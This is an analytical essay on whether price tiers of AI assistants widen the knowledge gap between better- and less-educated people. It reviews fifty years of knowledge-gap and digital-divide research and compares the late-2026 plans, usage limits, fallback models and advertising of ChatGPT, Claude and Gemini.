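# Paid and restricted tiers of AI models and the gap in what people know

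## The knowledge-gap hypothesis and the question it raises about AI

Companies offer AI assistants at several levels, or access tiers, which differ in price, model, limits or eligibility. Most companies have a free version that anyone can open in a browser, and a monthly subscription buys a stronger model, more use of it, or both. An access tier open to anyone who pays is a price tier, and the free version counts as one with a price of zero. Some models have a restricted release, which means they are available only to users whom the company or a government has selected.

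People ask these assistants what a rash might be, what a lease allows and how a tax rule works. If richer and better-educated people have better assistants, the gap between what they know and what everyone else knows may grow. This is one case of epistemic inequality, the unequal ability to find out, check and use what is true, whatever its cause. Communication researchers have studied a closely related case since 1970, when three academics at the University of Minnesota proposed that news widens the differences in what people know. Their proposal, the knowledge-gap hypothesis, dates from the era of newspapers and television and needs some revision before it fits AI.

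### The hypothesis of 1970

In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) hypothesized that as the mass media bring more information into a society, people of higher socioeconomic status will acquire it faster than people of lower status, so the gap between them "tends to increase rather than decrease". They used education as their indicator of status, as most researchers have since. The knowledge gap is the difference in knowledge of a subject between groups of higher and lower social status.

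According to Tichenor and colleagues' hypothesis, everyone may learn, but better educated people learn more in the same time. A public information campaign can therefore raise knowledge in every group and still widen the gap between them. A rise in knowledge among the less educated is not enough to refute the hypothesis, because that requires comparing the two groups' gains.

The hypothesis has two testable forms. In the first, people with more education gain knowledge of a heavily publicised topic faster than people with less, so a researcher asks the same question in surveys some years apart and compares the gains. In the second, education and knowledge should correlate more strongly on topics the press has covered heavily than on topics it has hardly covered, so a researcher can test people on both kinds of topic in the same month. The second test is cheaper, but it assumes that a little-covered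 topic would show the same pattern as a heavily covered one if the press covered it more. Tests of the hypothesis have since given mixed results.

Tichenor and colleagues gave five reasons why educated people should learn faster. Longer schooling improves reading and comprehension. It also gives people more prior knowledge, so they notice a topic when it comes up again and understand it more readily. Educated people tend to have wider social contacts, and so more people with whom to discuss public affairs. The fourth reason is selective exposure. Educated people seek out public-affairs news more often, and people in general accept and remember what fits their existing beliefs. The fifth reason is the medium. Most science and public-affairs news in 1970 came in print, which higher-status people read more and publishers fitted to their tastes. Newspapers also tended to drop a science topic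 once it was no longer new, whereas advertisers repeat a message until even inattentive people remember it.

Some of these causes reinforce each other. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley observed in 1947 that people who learn more become more interested, and then learn still more.

In their 1970 paper, Tichenor and colleagues also limited the hypothesis to public affairs and science news of more or less general appeal. Stock prices, society news, sport and gardening might not follow the pattern, because each has its own audience. They also assumed that people do not lose knowledge during the period under study, and that coverage has not yet reached the point of diminishing returns, or reaches it at different levels in different groups. The last assumption can fail because of a ceiling effect, in which a gap closes because the leading group has little or nothing left to learn on a subject. For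 example, once nearly every graduate knows that people have walked on the moon, the gap closes as non-graduates learn it too. Tichenor and colleagues expected ceiling effects to be uncommon in science and public affairs, since the media usually lose interest before the slower group has caught up.

They thought a wider gap could have benefits as well as harms. If educated people lead social and technical change, their faster learning may be useful to the whole society, though it may also raise tension between groups. They also thought television might be an exception, a "knowledge leveler", because its use varied less with education than newspaper reading did, and they called for research on this. At first sight, a free AI assistant seems a stronger candidate for that role than television was. It can put an answer in plainer words on request and fill in missing background, which would directly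 weaken two of the five causes.

### What price tiers add

The knowledge-gap hypothesis concerned one message reaching unequal audiences. A graduate and a factory worker who bought the same newspaper got the same article, so any gap in what people learned came from differences between readers or from who bought a paper in the first place. With price tiers, the source also differs. Two people on different plans can ask the same AI assistant the same question on the same day and get answers from different models. In ChatGPT, for example, the available models and usage limits depend on the user's plan, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

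*AI Literacy* (2026) compares premium models to lawyers, doctors and financial advisers, whose help has always depended on income, and argues that weaker free tiers reproduce the same inequality in access to AI. The comparison seems right but incomplete. People who cannot afford a lawyer know they don't have one, whereas free-tier users get a fluent, apparently complete answer and may have no way to tell what the more expensive model would have added.

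Morisco (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap Perspective*, takes nearly the opposite view. Morisco argues that because so many AI tools are open to everyone, inequality now depends less on access and more on how people evaluate answers. Better-educated users are more likely to question what a model produces, while less educated users may rely on it more directly. The paper is conceptual and presents no data. It also does not distinguish between AI systems, so it treats access as something people either have or lack, which price tiers put in doubt. But Morisco's idea remains a serious rival explanation. If most of the gap comes from how people judge answers, giving everyone the best model would do little to close it. The disagreement is over how much the tiers differ and how much the users differ, and neither paper measures either difference.

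A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it, so the boundary moves as the technology advances. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it even more loosely, as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without getting worse, and a free tier can improve every year while remaining behind the best paid tier. The access lag is the time between a capability's first use by anyone and its arrival in a cheaper or free tier.

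Companies measure and bill the use of language models in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. A long document uses more tokens than a short question, and a model uses more still when it works through a problem at length before replying, so companies have a reason to limit these heavier uses. Once users reach their plan's limit, a weaker "fallback model" answers instead, so even subscribers don't always get the same model throughout the day.

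An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps on a user's behalf. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other agents among the things such systems do, with little or no human oversight. The knowledge-gap hypothesis is harder to apply to agents than to chatbots. Someone whose agent has compared forty insurance policies may end up with the best one without learning anything about insurance, and a survey of knowledge would not measure that benefit.

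### From price tier to advantage

Four links connect a price tier with an advantage over other people:

1. who has which tier;
2. what that tier's answers are like;
3. what the user makes of the answers;
4. what that yields against others.

Any of these conditions can fail. If subscribers were no richer or better educated than free users, the tiers would divide people without widening the knowledge gap. If the paid model handled everyday questions no better than the free one, it would give subscribers no advantage there, even if it helped with hard questions.

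Conversion is the step in which a user turns access to an AI model into knowledge or better results. The causes from 1970 apply here too, since prior knowledge helps a user ask good questions and notice bad answers, and colleagues pass on ways of working. The purpose of use probably matters as well. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) suggests that using AI for work or schooling rather than leisure could put people on different economic paths in the long run. A count of users is therefore a poor measure of who benefits, and *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) cautions against treating adoption or overall frequency of use as engagement.

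The last link depends on what the knowledge is for. A person who learns how to treat a burn loses nothing when the neighbours learn it too. But knowledge that gives one side an edge in a lawsuit, or one applicant an edge for a job, helps less once the rival has it too. A benefit that comes from being better equipped than a rival is called a positional advantage.

Research on the digital divide, the unequal access to and use of digital technology, describes a similar sequence of three levels. The first-level divide is between people who have the technology and people who do not. *Second-Level Digital Divide* (Hargittai, 2001) describes differences in skills and habits among people who are already online. *The third-level digital divide* (van Deursen and Helsper, 2015) uses that label for differences in outcomes, meaning the tangible benefits that people get from being online.

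Price tiers fit this scheme awkwardly. Access is usually treated as a yes-or-no matter, so a free user has already crossed the first-level divide, yet still lacks what a subscriber has. *Beyond Automation* (2025) puts tight quotas and unstable access to AI platforms under the second level, alongside insufficient training, on the grounds that people in these conditions use AI only occasionally and build little skill. That may well be true, but the supplier sets the quota, while the lack of training is on the user's side. It is safer to treat the tier and the user's skill separately, because a remedy for one does nothing about the other.

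The sequence can also reinforce itself. Lin, Jin and Chen (2025) point out in *Digitalization, Psychological Well-Being, and the Third-Level Digital Divide* that people who get high returns offline from using the internet can use them to improve their access and skills. Similarly, a freelancer who wins a contract with the help of a paid AI model can pay for the next year's subscription out of the fee.

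An example with invented numbers shows how the links combine. Suppose that 40% of graduates and 10% of other people pay for the better tier, that the paid model answers 90 questions in 100 correctly and the free one 80, and that everybody learns something from half of the correct answers. Graduates then get 84 correct answers on average and learn from 42 of them, while other people get 81 and learn from 40.5. The groups differ by 30 percentage points in who pays and the models by 10 points in accuracy, but the gap in learning is only 1.5 answers per 100 questions.

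Suppose conversion differs too, so that graduates learn from 60% of the correct answers and the others from 40%. The gap rises to 18 (50.4 against 32.4). If a government then bought the paid model for everyone, graduates would learn from 54 answers and the others from 36. Both groups would gain, but the gap would still be 18. Other invented numbers would give other results, and a larger difference in quality between the tiers would make the subsidy look much better. Still, the example shows why we can learn little about the knowledge gap from facts about subscriptions alone.

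### Difference and ratio

Whether a gap has widened depends partly on the measure. In this example, again with invented numbers, two groups take the same 100-question test before and after AI assistants come into general use.

| Invented scores | Less educated | Better educated | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| After | 40 | 60 | 20 | 1.5 |

The difference between the two groups' scores has doubled, while the ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.5. The better-educated group's score rose by more questions (40 against 30), but it only tripled, while the less educated group's score quadrupled.

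While both groups are learning, the difference between them grows whenever the leading group gains more points than the other. The ratio grows only if the leading group gains a larger percentage of what it already had, which is harder when it starts higher. A growing ratio therefore always comes with a growing difference, but the difference can grow while the ratio shrinks. The gap also widens if we take the ratio of wrong answers instead of right ones. The less educated group began with 12.5% more wrong answers than the more educated group (90 against 80) and finished with 50% more (60 against 40).

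Tichenor and colleagues used the correlation coefficient for much of their evidence. It measures how closely people's knowledge follows their education, not the difference or ratio between group averages. The correlation can fall while the difference between those averages grows, if scores within each group spread out enough.

The knowledge gap as defined above is a difference, so it has widened in the example. How much that matters depends on how people use what they know. For someone who wants to understand a diagnosis, rising from 10 to 40 probably matters more than any change in the gap with better-educated patients. A tenant negotiating with a landlord benefits less from a score of 40 if the landlord has gone from 20 to 60.

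## What fifty years of knowledge-gap studies found

Since 1970, researchers have tested the knowledge-gap hypothesis on news about many topics, including spaceflight, smoking, elections and COVID-19. They almost always find that better-educated people know more. The evidence that the gap grows as more information comes out is weaker, and one of the original tests supports that claim less than it seemed to.

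### The evidence of 1970

Tichenor and colleagues offered four kinds of evidence, mostly from data others had collected. The most striking came from national polls that asked Americans whether people would reach the moon in the foreseeable future. In 1949, fewer than 20% of the college-educated thought so. By 1965, more than 80% did, compared with 38% of people with only a grade-school education. The gap between the two groups therefore grew from under 20 percentage points to over 42.

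The polls measured a belief about the future, though, and Tichenor and colleagues treated it as knowledge. Someone could doubt in 1949 that people would land on the moon without being ignorant of any fact. Three of the polls also asked about the next 20 years, while the 1954 poll asked about the next 50. Nobody measured how much coverage the respondents had seen, and other things changed over those 16 years. By 1965, for example, the college group contained more young people. Polls on earth satellites and on the link between smoking and cancer showed a similar pattern, although the correlation between education and belief in the cancer link was still low in the later poll.

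A gap can also open within hours. Richard Budd, Malcolm MacLean and Arthur Barnes studied how people heard about two events in 1964, the resignation of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and the scandal around Walter Jenkins, an aide to President Johnson. Better-educated people heard the news sooner, and the gap in awareness widened over the two days of the study, although the researchers had expected such major news to reduce the usual differences between groups. Such a gap probably matters less, because nearly everyone eventually hears news of this kind.

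If more news widens the knowledge gap, a newspaper strike should narrow it. Merrill Samuelson had collected data in 1959 that allowed a rough test. He gave an 11-item current-events quiz to people in a community whose newspapers had been on strike for a week and to people in a nearby community whose daily paper was still coming out.

| Average correct answers out of 11 | High school | College | Difference |
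|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers on strike | 4.07 | 4.51 | 0.44 |
| Newspaper still publishing | 4.38 | 5.46 | 1.08 |

The knowledge gap between college-educated and high-school-educated people was less than half as large in the community that lost its newspaper to the strike. College-educated people scored 0.95 lower there than in the other community, and people with a high-school education scored 0.31 lower. This fits the idea that educated people get more out of newspapers and so lose more without them. But nobody had tested either community before the strike. The community with a paper was smaller, less industrialised and generally better off, so its gap may already have been larger. If the strike did narrow the gap, it did so by leaving both groups less informed.

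The only new data came from a reading experiment in Minneapolis and St. Paul in April 1968. Interviewers visited a sample of 600 people and asked each to read two science articles from local newspapers. They took each article back and asked the reader what was in it. The experts quoted in the articles rated the accuracy of every statement the reader made. A reader's understanding was measured as the number of statements rated above the middle of a seven-point scale. Tichenor and colleagues sorted the articles by how often their topic had been on the front page of a local daily in the previous year. They expected education and understanding to correlate more strongly for topics with more publicity.

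The table gives their correlations, with the number of readers in brackets. The last column gives the result of a test, which they did not report, of whether the two correlations in a row differ by more than chance would explain.

| Articles | More publicised | Less publicised | z for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and biology, read first | .109 (84) | .032 (111) | 0.5 |
| Medicine and biology, read second | .264 (90) | .165 (108) | 0.7 |
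| Social science, read first | .278 (104) | .228 (93) | 0.4 |
| Social science, read second | .282 (91) | .117 (97) | 1.2 |

Tichenor and colleagues acknowledged that publicity made no significant difference for the articles people read first. For the second articles, they pointed out that the correlations differed significantly from zero on the more publicised topics but not on the less publicised ones. However, the hypothesis is about the difference between the correlations, which comparing each one with zero does not test.

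Fisher's test compares the two correlations directly. It converts each correlation r into ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), whose sampling error depends almost entirely on the number of people. For the social-science articles read second, .282 becomes 0.290 and .117 becomes 0.118, a difference of 0.172. The standard error of that difference is √(1/(91 − 3) + 1/(97 − 3)), or 0.148. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a z of about 1.2, well below the usual threshold of 1.96. If publicity had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in four.

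All four differences are in the predicted direction, which is mildly encouraging. But combining them raises z to only about 1.4, even if we treat them as independent, which they weren't because most people read two articles. The experiment would have needed about 530 readers in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the last row. It had fewer than 100, so it provides little evidence about the effect of publicity in either direction.

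### Two meta-analyses that disagree

In a 2009 meta-analysis, Hwang and Jeong pooled 71 results from 46 studies and found a moderate average correlation of .28 between education and knowledge. If both follow a bell curve, about 59% of the better-educated half will know more than the median person, compared with about 41% of the less-educated half.

Hwang and Jeong found no sign that the gap grew over time or with more publicity. They concluded that this "does not offer strong support for the knowledge gap hypothesis", as quoted in *Knowledge Gap Research* (2010), a blog post about their analysis. Their result supports the existence of a gap, but not the hypothesis's account of how it widens.

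Ten years later, in *What we do and don't know*, Lind and Boomgaarden (2019) analysed studies published between 1966 and 2018. They too found that educated people know more, whichever country the data came from. Unlike Hwang and Jeong, they also found support for the central claim that more media information widens the gap. Print and especially online media appeared to widen it, while television left it about the same.

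The dates probably explain part of the disagreement. The 35 years of research that Hwang and Jeong reviewed ended when online news was still new. Lind and Boomgaarden had another decade of studies to draw on, and they saw the effect most clearly online.

The two analyses may also have measured different things. One sorted studies by how much publicity a topic received, while Lind and Boomgaarden's findings on particular media concern people's use of those media. Keen readers see far more coverage of a heavily publicised election than people who skip the news, so sorting studies by publicity can miss an effect that shows up when researchers ask people what they read.

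A third possibility is that differences between the tests hid the effect of publicity. In Hwang and Jeong's data, the gap was larger when answers had to be correct than when researchers measured beliefs, for instance by counting the arguments a person could list, good or bad. If studies of well-known topics used the more lenient measures more often, the effects of publicity and measurement could cancel out. Any comparison between separate studies can have this problem, including Lind and Boomgaarden's.

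I would keep the two verdicts separate. The link between education and knowledge is solid, while a widening gap is plausible for text and online media but far from a general law. Lind and Boomgaarden add that education predicts knowledge only on politically uncontested topics. This fits the "belief gap" hypothesis that people's political outlook explains their beliefs about a contested topic better than their schooling does.

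### Ceilings, local disputes and television

In 1977 Ettema and Kline pointed out that gaps can close because of ceiling effects, which have several possible causes. There may be little to know about a subject, as with the date of an election. The news may keep repeating the same few facts even though there is more to know, so attentive people stop learning while others catch up. Or the test may be too easy to measure what the leading group has gone on to learn. In that last case the measured gap closes while the real one remains, and the study will wrongly find that information made people more equal.

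Conflict can also narrow a gap. Tichenor and colleagues revisited their hypothesis in 1975 with data from Minnesota communities, and found that knowledge was more evenly spread when an issue affected the whole community and people were fighting over it. This was especially likely in small, homogeneous places. If the council wants to put a landfill at the end of the road, people hear about it from their neighbours whether or not they read the newspaper. Schooling then matters less, because everyone has a reason to find out and people to ask.

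The 1970 paper suggested that television might be an exception, and results on it have been mixed. *Citizens, Knowledge, and the Information Environment* (2006) reports that educated Americans learned disproportionately more from newspaper coverage, whereas television coverage benefited the least educated almost as much as the most educated. On those figures, television widens the gap only slightly. Other researchers had found that television news benefited less educated people more than it did more educated people. *Education, Need for Cognition, and Campaign Interest as Moderators of News Effects*, an attempt to replicate that finding, gave it only mixed support.

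In the most careful test, *The Knowledge Gap Hypothesis Across Modality*, Boukes and Vliegenthart (2019) surveyed people in the Netherlands three times between February and July 2015. The first survey had 6,386 respondents and the last had 3,270. In the first, they recorded how often people used particular news programmes, newspapers and websites. In the two later surveys, they asked about facts that had only just become news, such as which state-owned bank was in trouble over its directors' bonuses. People could hardly have learned these facts at school, so those who answered correctly had probably learned them from recent news.

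Better-educated people learned more between surveys, and so did people who used more news of any kind. Television news helped less-educated people more than better-educated people, and less-educated people also watched slightly more of it. Newspapers and news websites helped both groups equally, which contradicts the idea that text favours the educated.

The levelling effect was small, however. Someone one standard deviation above average in education gained 0.08 more correct answers per survey than someone with average education. An extra standard deviation of television news, about five more programmes a week, reduced that advantage by roughly 0.01. The result was statistically significant in the main analysis (p = .024) but only borderline (p = .10) when Boukes and Vliegenthart re-estimated it by bootstrapping, which relies less on assumptions about how the data are distributed. The effect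 may have been small partly because each later survey contained only two new questions and people gained 1.45 correct answers on average, which left well-informed people little room to gain from extra viewing.

### Motivation and choice

Ettema and Kline's second objection to the original hypothesis was that less-educated people may know less about a subject because they have less use for it, not because they are worse at learning. On this view, the gap should be between people who want the information and people who don't, and education matters only to the extent that it is correlated with wanting it.

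Prior (2005), in *News vs. Entertainment*, applied a similar idea to cable television and the internet. When American viewers had only a few channels, all of which showed news in the early evening, many people watched the news rather than turn off the set, and they learned some politics by accident. With dozens of channels, people who like news can watch more of it, while people who prefer comedies can avoid it. The gap in political knowledge between them should therefore grow even if everyone has the same channels.

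To test this, Prior surveyed 2,358 US residents in 2002 and interviewed 1,650 of them again in 2003. He asked them to pick their favourites from ten types of programme and used the rank they gave news to measure how much they liked it. Among people with neither cable nor internet access at home, liking news made little difference to what they knew about politics a year later. Among people with both, those who liked news best knew about 27% more than those who disliked it. The corresponding difference between the most and the least educated respondents was about 9%.

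The 27% figure compares two extremes, since only 5% of respondents ranked news first and 3% disliked it. Half the sample was indifferent, and people with both media who ranked news first or second knew 16% more than this indifferent half. Prior's calculation also holds people's 2002 scores constant, so the comparison with education leaves out most of the effect schooling had already had on their knowledge. The interaction between cable and preference barely passes a one-sided significance test. In surveys from 1996 and 2000, Prior found the same pattern for cable but no effect of internet access on the link between preference and knowledge. The idea seems right to me, but the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

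If more media choice widens knowledge gaps, political knowledge within countries should have become more unequal as the internet spread. In *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps*, Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen (2021) tested this in 18 democracies between 1996 and 2015, when the share of people using the internet daily rose from 7% to more than 80%. They used surveys in which people placed their country's parties on a left-right scale, and scored each person by how close the answers came to experts' placements. They then calculated a Gini coefficient for each country, a measure economists use for income inequality, which runs from 0 (everyone knows the same amount) to 1 (one person has all the knowledge).

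In most countries the inequality hardly changed. It fell in France and Germany, where the least informed fifth of the population improved. It rose slightly in Australia, Israel, Denmark and the United States, and the least informed fifth of Americans lost ground considerably. Education did not become a better predictor of knowledge over time, and neither did interest in politics in Norway, where surveys also measured it.

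The Gini coefficient is a relative measure, so it can stay the same while the difference in points grows, but the scores of the top and bottom fifths were also fairly stable in most countries. A more serious worry is that people may learn where parties stand at school or from their parents, in which case changes in the media would hardly affect their answers. Haugsgjerd and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with factual questions about politics and current affairs, and again found no general increase. On these questions, the gap between more and less educated Americans did not grow either, so even the American exception is uncertain.

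Prior's result and this one are compatible. Preference can matter more for individuals while national inequality stays the same, for example because people still come across political news on social media without looking for it. But the comparison shows that more choice does not produce more inequality everywhere.

### Do people differ in what they see or in what they take in?

Educated people may learn more from the news because they see more of it, or because they take in more from the same amount. Older surveys could not easily separate these explanations, because people are bad at remembering what they have read.

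Wirz, de León and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Knowledge Gaps*, used records of people's online behaviour to get around this. COVID-19 news made up a smaller share of what less-educated people read, but they learned more than better-educated people from the COVID-19 news they saw. Wirz and colleagues conclude that knowledge gaps come mainly from who chooses to follow the news. The difference in learning may be partly another ceiling effect, as people who already know the basics gain less from one more article.

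Ulloa, Leonard and colleagues (2026), in *The Knowledge Gap in a High-Choice Media Environment*, found nearly the reverse for online search. In a field experiment in Germany, they encouraged randomly chosen participants, some with words and some with money, to look up three policy topics: child support, the energy transition and the legalisation of cannabis. Browser software recorded what participants did. The encouragement led people to search more, and those with different levels of education searched about equally. But the gains in knowledge were concentrated among participants who had more education or already knew more about how government works. An analysis that Ulloa and colleagues describe as exploratory suggests that these participants were better at navigating the search results.

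I think the difference between news and search explains much of this conflict. In a news article, a journalist has already decided what matters and put it in order. Search engine users have to choose the words, pick among the results and recognize bad pages, so skill matters more. A small South Korean experiment offers some support for this. In *Knowledge acquisition gaps*, Yang and Grabe tested 123 people and found that those with more education understood the news equally well in a newspaper and online, while those with less education learned more from the newspaper. The Dutch survey found no such disadvantage for news websites, so format cannot be the whole explanation.

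AI assistants write a finished explanation, as a journalist would, but the user first has to think of a question and phrase it. Whether the explanation or the need to ask for it matters more will affect who learns most from them.

A knowledge gap does not close if everyone learns the same amount. *Raising the floor or closing the gap* reports a large experiment on what people learned about the crisis in Syria. In the experiment, news had similar effects on people with different media preferences. Everyone learned, but the gap between politically engaged and disengaged people persisted or grew.

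### Information that people pay for

Most of this research treats information as available to everyone. Cable television is a partial exception, because people had to pay for it. In Prior's survey, 81% of respondents had cable or satellite, and he adjusted for income and education because some households couldn't afford either.

Paying for cable did not make people better informed in general. Prior estimated that, compared with a similar person without cable, a subscriber who ranked news first gained about 0.4 points on the knowledge scale over the year, while one who was indifferent to news lost about 0.5. These figures are imprecise, but they suggest that some households bought cable and used it to avoid the news. Similarly, someone may buy a better AI model to make pictures or write code and learn nothing more about medicine or law.

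News paywalls are a closer parallel to price tiers than cable is, since people who do not pay cannot read the article. Surveys of news use rarely separate the effect of price from that of the medium. Boukes and Vliegenthart, for example, combined reading of free papers such as *Metro* and paid ones such as *NRC Handelsblad* into a single score, so their results cannot show the effect of a paywall.

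The 1959 strike gives a very rough idea of what to expect. Unlike the strike, a paywall takes the paper away only from people who don't pay. If everyone with a college education paid and nobody else did, the relevant comparison in Samuelson's data would be between college-educated people with a paper, who scored 5.46, and people with a high-school education and no paper, who scored 4.07. That gap is 1.39, compared with 1.08 where both groups had the paper. In this crude comparison between two different communities, unequal access adds 0.31 to the 1.08 gap. The true figure today could be smaller, because free news sites and broadcasters offer much of the same information, or larger if the paid source has no good substitute.

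To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to test readers of different education levels before and after a newspaper introduces a paywall, and compare them with readers of a paper that stays free. The same design could be used to study what happens when an AI company moves a model from its free tier to a paid one.

### When to expect a wider gap

Evidence from news suggests several conditions that make a growing gap more likely. To check whether they have the same effect with AI, researchers need to test graduates and others before and after, then test directly whether their gains differ. Reporting only that graduates improved significantly and others did not would repeat the mistake of the Minneapolis experiment.

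1. Better-educated people use the source more for the subject in question. For AI, the relevant figure is the share of each group that asks an assistant about, say, health or politics.

2. People have to find and judge the information themselves. Researchers can give everyone the same model and have some people write their own questions while others read a ready-made answer. If the gap grows more among those who write their own questions, skill in asking is part of the cause.

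3. The leading group still has something to learn. The test needs questions that are hard enough for few graduates to get full marks, or a ceiling effect may pass for progress towards equality.

4. Most people have no pressing reason to learn about the subject. A new rule that affects everyone's rent should produce a smaller gap than a discovery in astronomy, and researchers can compare the two with the same assistant.

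5. The subject is politically uncontested. On contested ones, researchers should record people's political views as well as their education, because schooling may explain little of what they believe.

6. The supply of information dries up before slower learners catch up. Newspapers drop old stories, but an assistant will still explain last year's news to anyone who asks. If late learners benefit from this, a second test some months later should show a smaller gap than the first.

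7. People who already know more also get a better source. Research on news offers the least help here. The cleanest check would be to assign the free and paid versions of an assistant at random within each education group. That would show how much the paid version adds to what people learn, and whether it adds more for graduates. Multiplied by the share of each group that actually pays, the result would give an estimate of how much the price tiers widen the gap.

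## How companies divide access by price

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini each have a free plan, a plan at about $20 a month and at least one at $100 or more. The more expensive plans offer stronger models and higher usage limits, and often more thinking time per question and access to agents.

### The plans in late 2026

The table lists US prices and the strongest model each plan offers in ordinary chat. The ChatGPT models are as of late October 2026, and the other entries date from November and early December.

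| Plan | Price a month | Strongest model in chat | Amount of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | $0 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Unlimited text; limits on tools |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Unlimited text; higher limits on tools |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol | Limits on longer thinking |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6 Pro | Weekly limit on GPT-6 Pro |
| Claude Free | $0 | Sonnet | Less than Claude Pro |
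| Claude Pro | $20 | Opus; Fable for an extra charge | Anthropic's basic paid allowance |
| Claude Max | $100 | Fable, for up to half the weekly limit | 5 times Claude Pro |
| Gemini Free | $0 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for some questions | Google's standard limit |
| Google AI Plus | $4.99 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 2 times free |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | Gemini 4 Neon | 4 times free |
| Google AI Ultra | $99.99 or $199.99 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 20 or 80 times free |

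The cheapest paid plan does not always buy a better model. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* lists higher limits on images, files and data analysis for Go subscribers, but they get the same GPT-5.6 Luna as free users. ChatGPT users get a better model when they move from the $8 plan to the $20 plan. Claude users get access to stronger models at two prices. Opus is available from the $20 plan, while Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, is a standard part of the plan only from $100. Claude also has an Ultra plan above Max, with ten times Pro's weekly use.

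More expensive plans also allow more thinking time, which often helps with hard questions. ChatGPT's Free and Go users can press a Think button to have Luna think longer. Plus subscribers can choose Medium or High thinking with GPT-6 Sol, and Pro subscribers can also choose Extra High or GPT-6 Pro.

Agents mostly require a paid plan. According to Anthropic's comparison of its plans, free users cannot hand off or schedule tasks, use the programming agent Claude Code, or run the Research feature. Google gives free users a similar feature, Deep Research, but its web-browsing agent requires at least the $4.99 plan. OpenAI gives free users access to its programming tool Codex with GPT-5.6 Terra, a more capable model than Luna, so they can get a better model for programming than for questions about, for example, a lease.

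Memory differs less consistently between free and paid plans. Claude remembers earlier conversations on every plan. Depending on the model, Claude's free users can also have as large a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) as its subscribers. In April 2026, by contrast, Google gave people without a plan a 32,000-token window and Pro subscribers a million-token one. Google equates a million tokens with about 1,500 pages, so free users had room for roughly 48 pages.

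It is hard to say what the AI alone costs because plans can include other services. According to Google's *Get more out of Gemini*, the $19.99 plan includes five terabytes of storage and a limited form of YouTube Premium. It also gives access to Carbon in Google Search, but not in the Gemini app. Prices don't rise in proportion to the amount of use allowed. Google's $4.99 and $199.99 plans cost about $2.50 for each amount of use equal to the free allowance, and the two plans in between cost about $5.

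Companies also change what each plan includes. Until July 19, 2026, Claude Pro subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 at no extra cost, but they now pay for each use, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. In September, OpenAI replaced the voice model on the Go plan with a "mini" version. That month it also announced a cut to the $200 plan's allowance, then cancelled the cut and raised the allowance of subscribers who already had a lower one.

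### What happens to a free user's question

A tenant with a free ChatGPT account who asks whether a landlord can keep the deposit because of a worn carpet gets an answer from GPT-5.6 Luna. If the answer seems thin, the tenant can press Think to have the same model spend longer on the question. The tenant can't switch to GPT-6 Sol in the chat, but everyday text chats have no limit apart from safeguards against abuse, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*.

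The limits begin to apply when the tenant uploads the lease. File uploads, data analysis, images and voice have separate allowances. When one runs out, ChatGPT notifies the tenant, and that tool stops working until the allowance resets. A long conversation can also fill the context window. ChatGPT may then offer to start a new chat with a summary of the old one. The summary may leave out an earlier instruction or the exact wording of something the tenant typed.

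A Plus subscriber can put the same question to GPT-6 Sol at High. If that uses up the thinking allowance, ChatGPT may switch to another model. When someone on the $200 plan reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically moves them down to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium. OpenAI says ChatGPT shows the reset time when available, but does not describe a message telling users that the model has changed.

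Fallback models in ChatGPT's text chats now mainly affect paying users. As late as June 2026, free users got ten messages every five hours before a weaker model took over, according to Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR. One user recalled a notification that "Your time has run out". Free users can now send more messages, but they get the weaker model from the first one and no longer see a notice marking the point after which answers might be worse.

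On Gemini's free tier, Google's software, not the user, decides whether to use Hydrogen based on the wording of the prompt, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026), a Chinese news article on the model's release. Two free users who word their questions differently may therefore get different models. When they reach their usage limit, free users have to wait, while subscribers are moved to Google's most basic model until the limit resets, according to the journalist David Nield. In April, Google promised on its help page to notify users shortly before they reach the limit and again when they reach it.

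Anthropic describes no automatic fallback for Claude's free plan. Free users get Sonnet or the smaller Haiku, and when they reach the limit they have to wait or upgrade. Paying users can turn on credits to keep working at an extra charge. A Max subscriber who has used up the Fable allowance must either pay for more or pick another model. This is less convenient than an automatic switch, but the subscriber knows which model is answering. A silent switch is a particular problem for someone trying to learn, because good answers from the stronger model are a reason to trust the weaker model's answers later.

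### Advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, and has since extended them to other countries. Ads may appear on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, but not on Plus or Pro.

According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, labelled ads appear below an answer, and advertisers cannot influence the answer. OpenAI's system picks ads based on their relevance to the conversation and advertisers' bids. If the user has left personalisation on, it can also use past chats and memory. OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about personal health, mental health and politics, and does not show them to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors.

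Free users can also turn off the ads, but they then get fewer messages a day and may lose image generation and deep research. These reductions give a rough idea of how much of the free plan OpenAI expects the ads to support.

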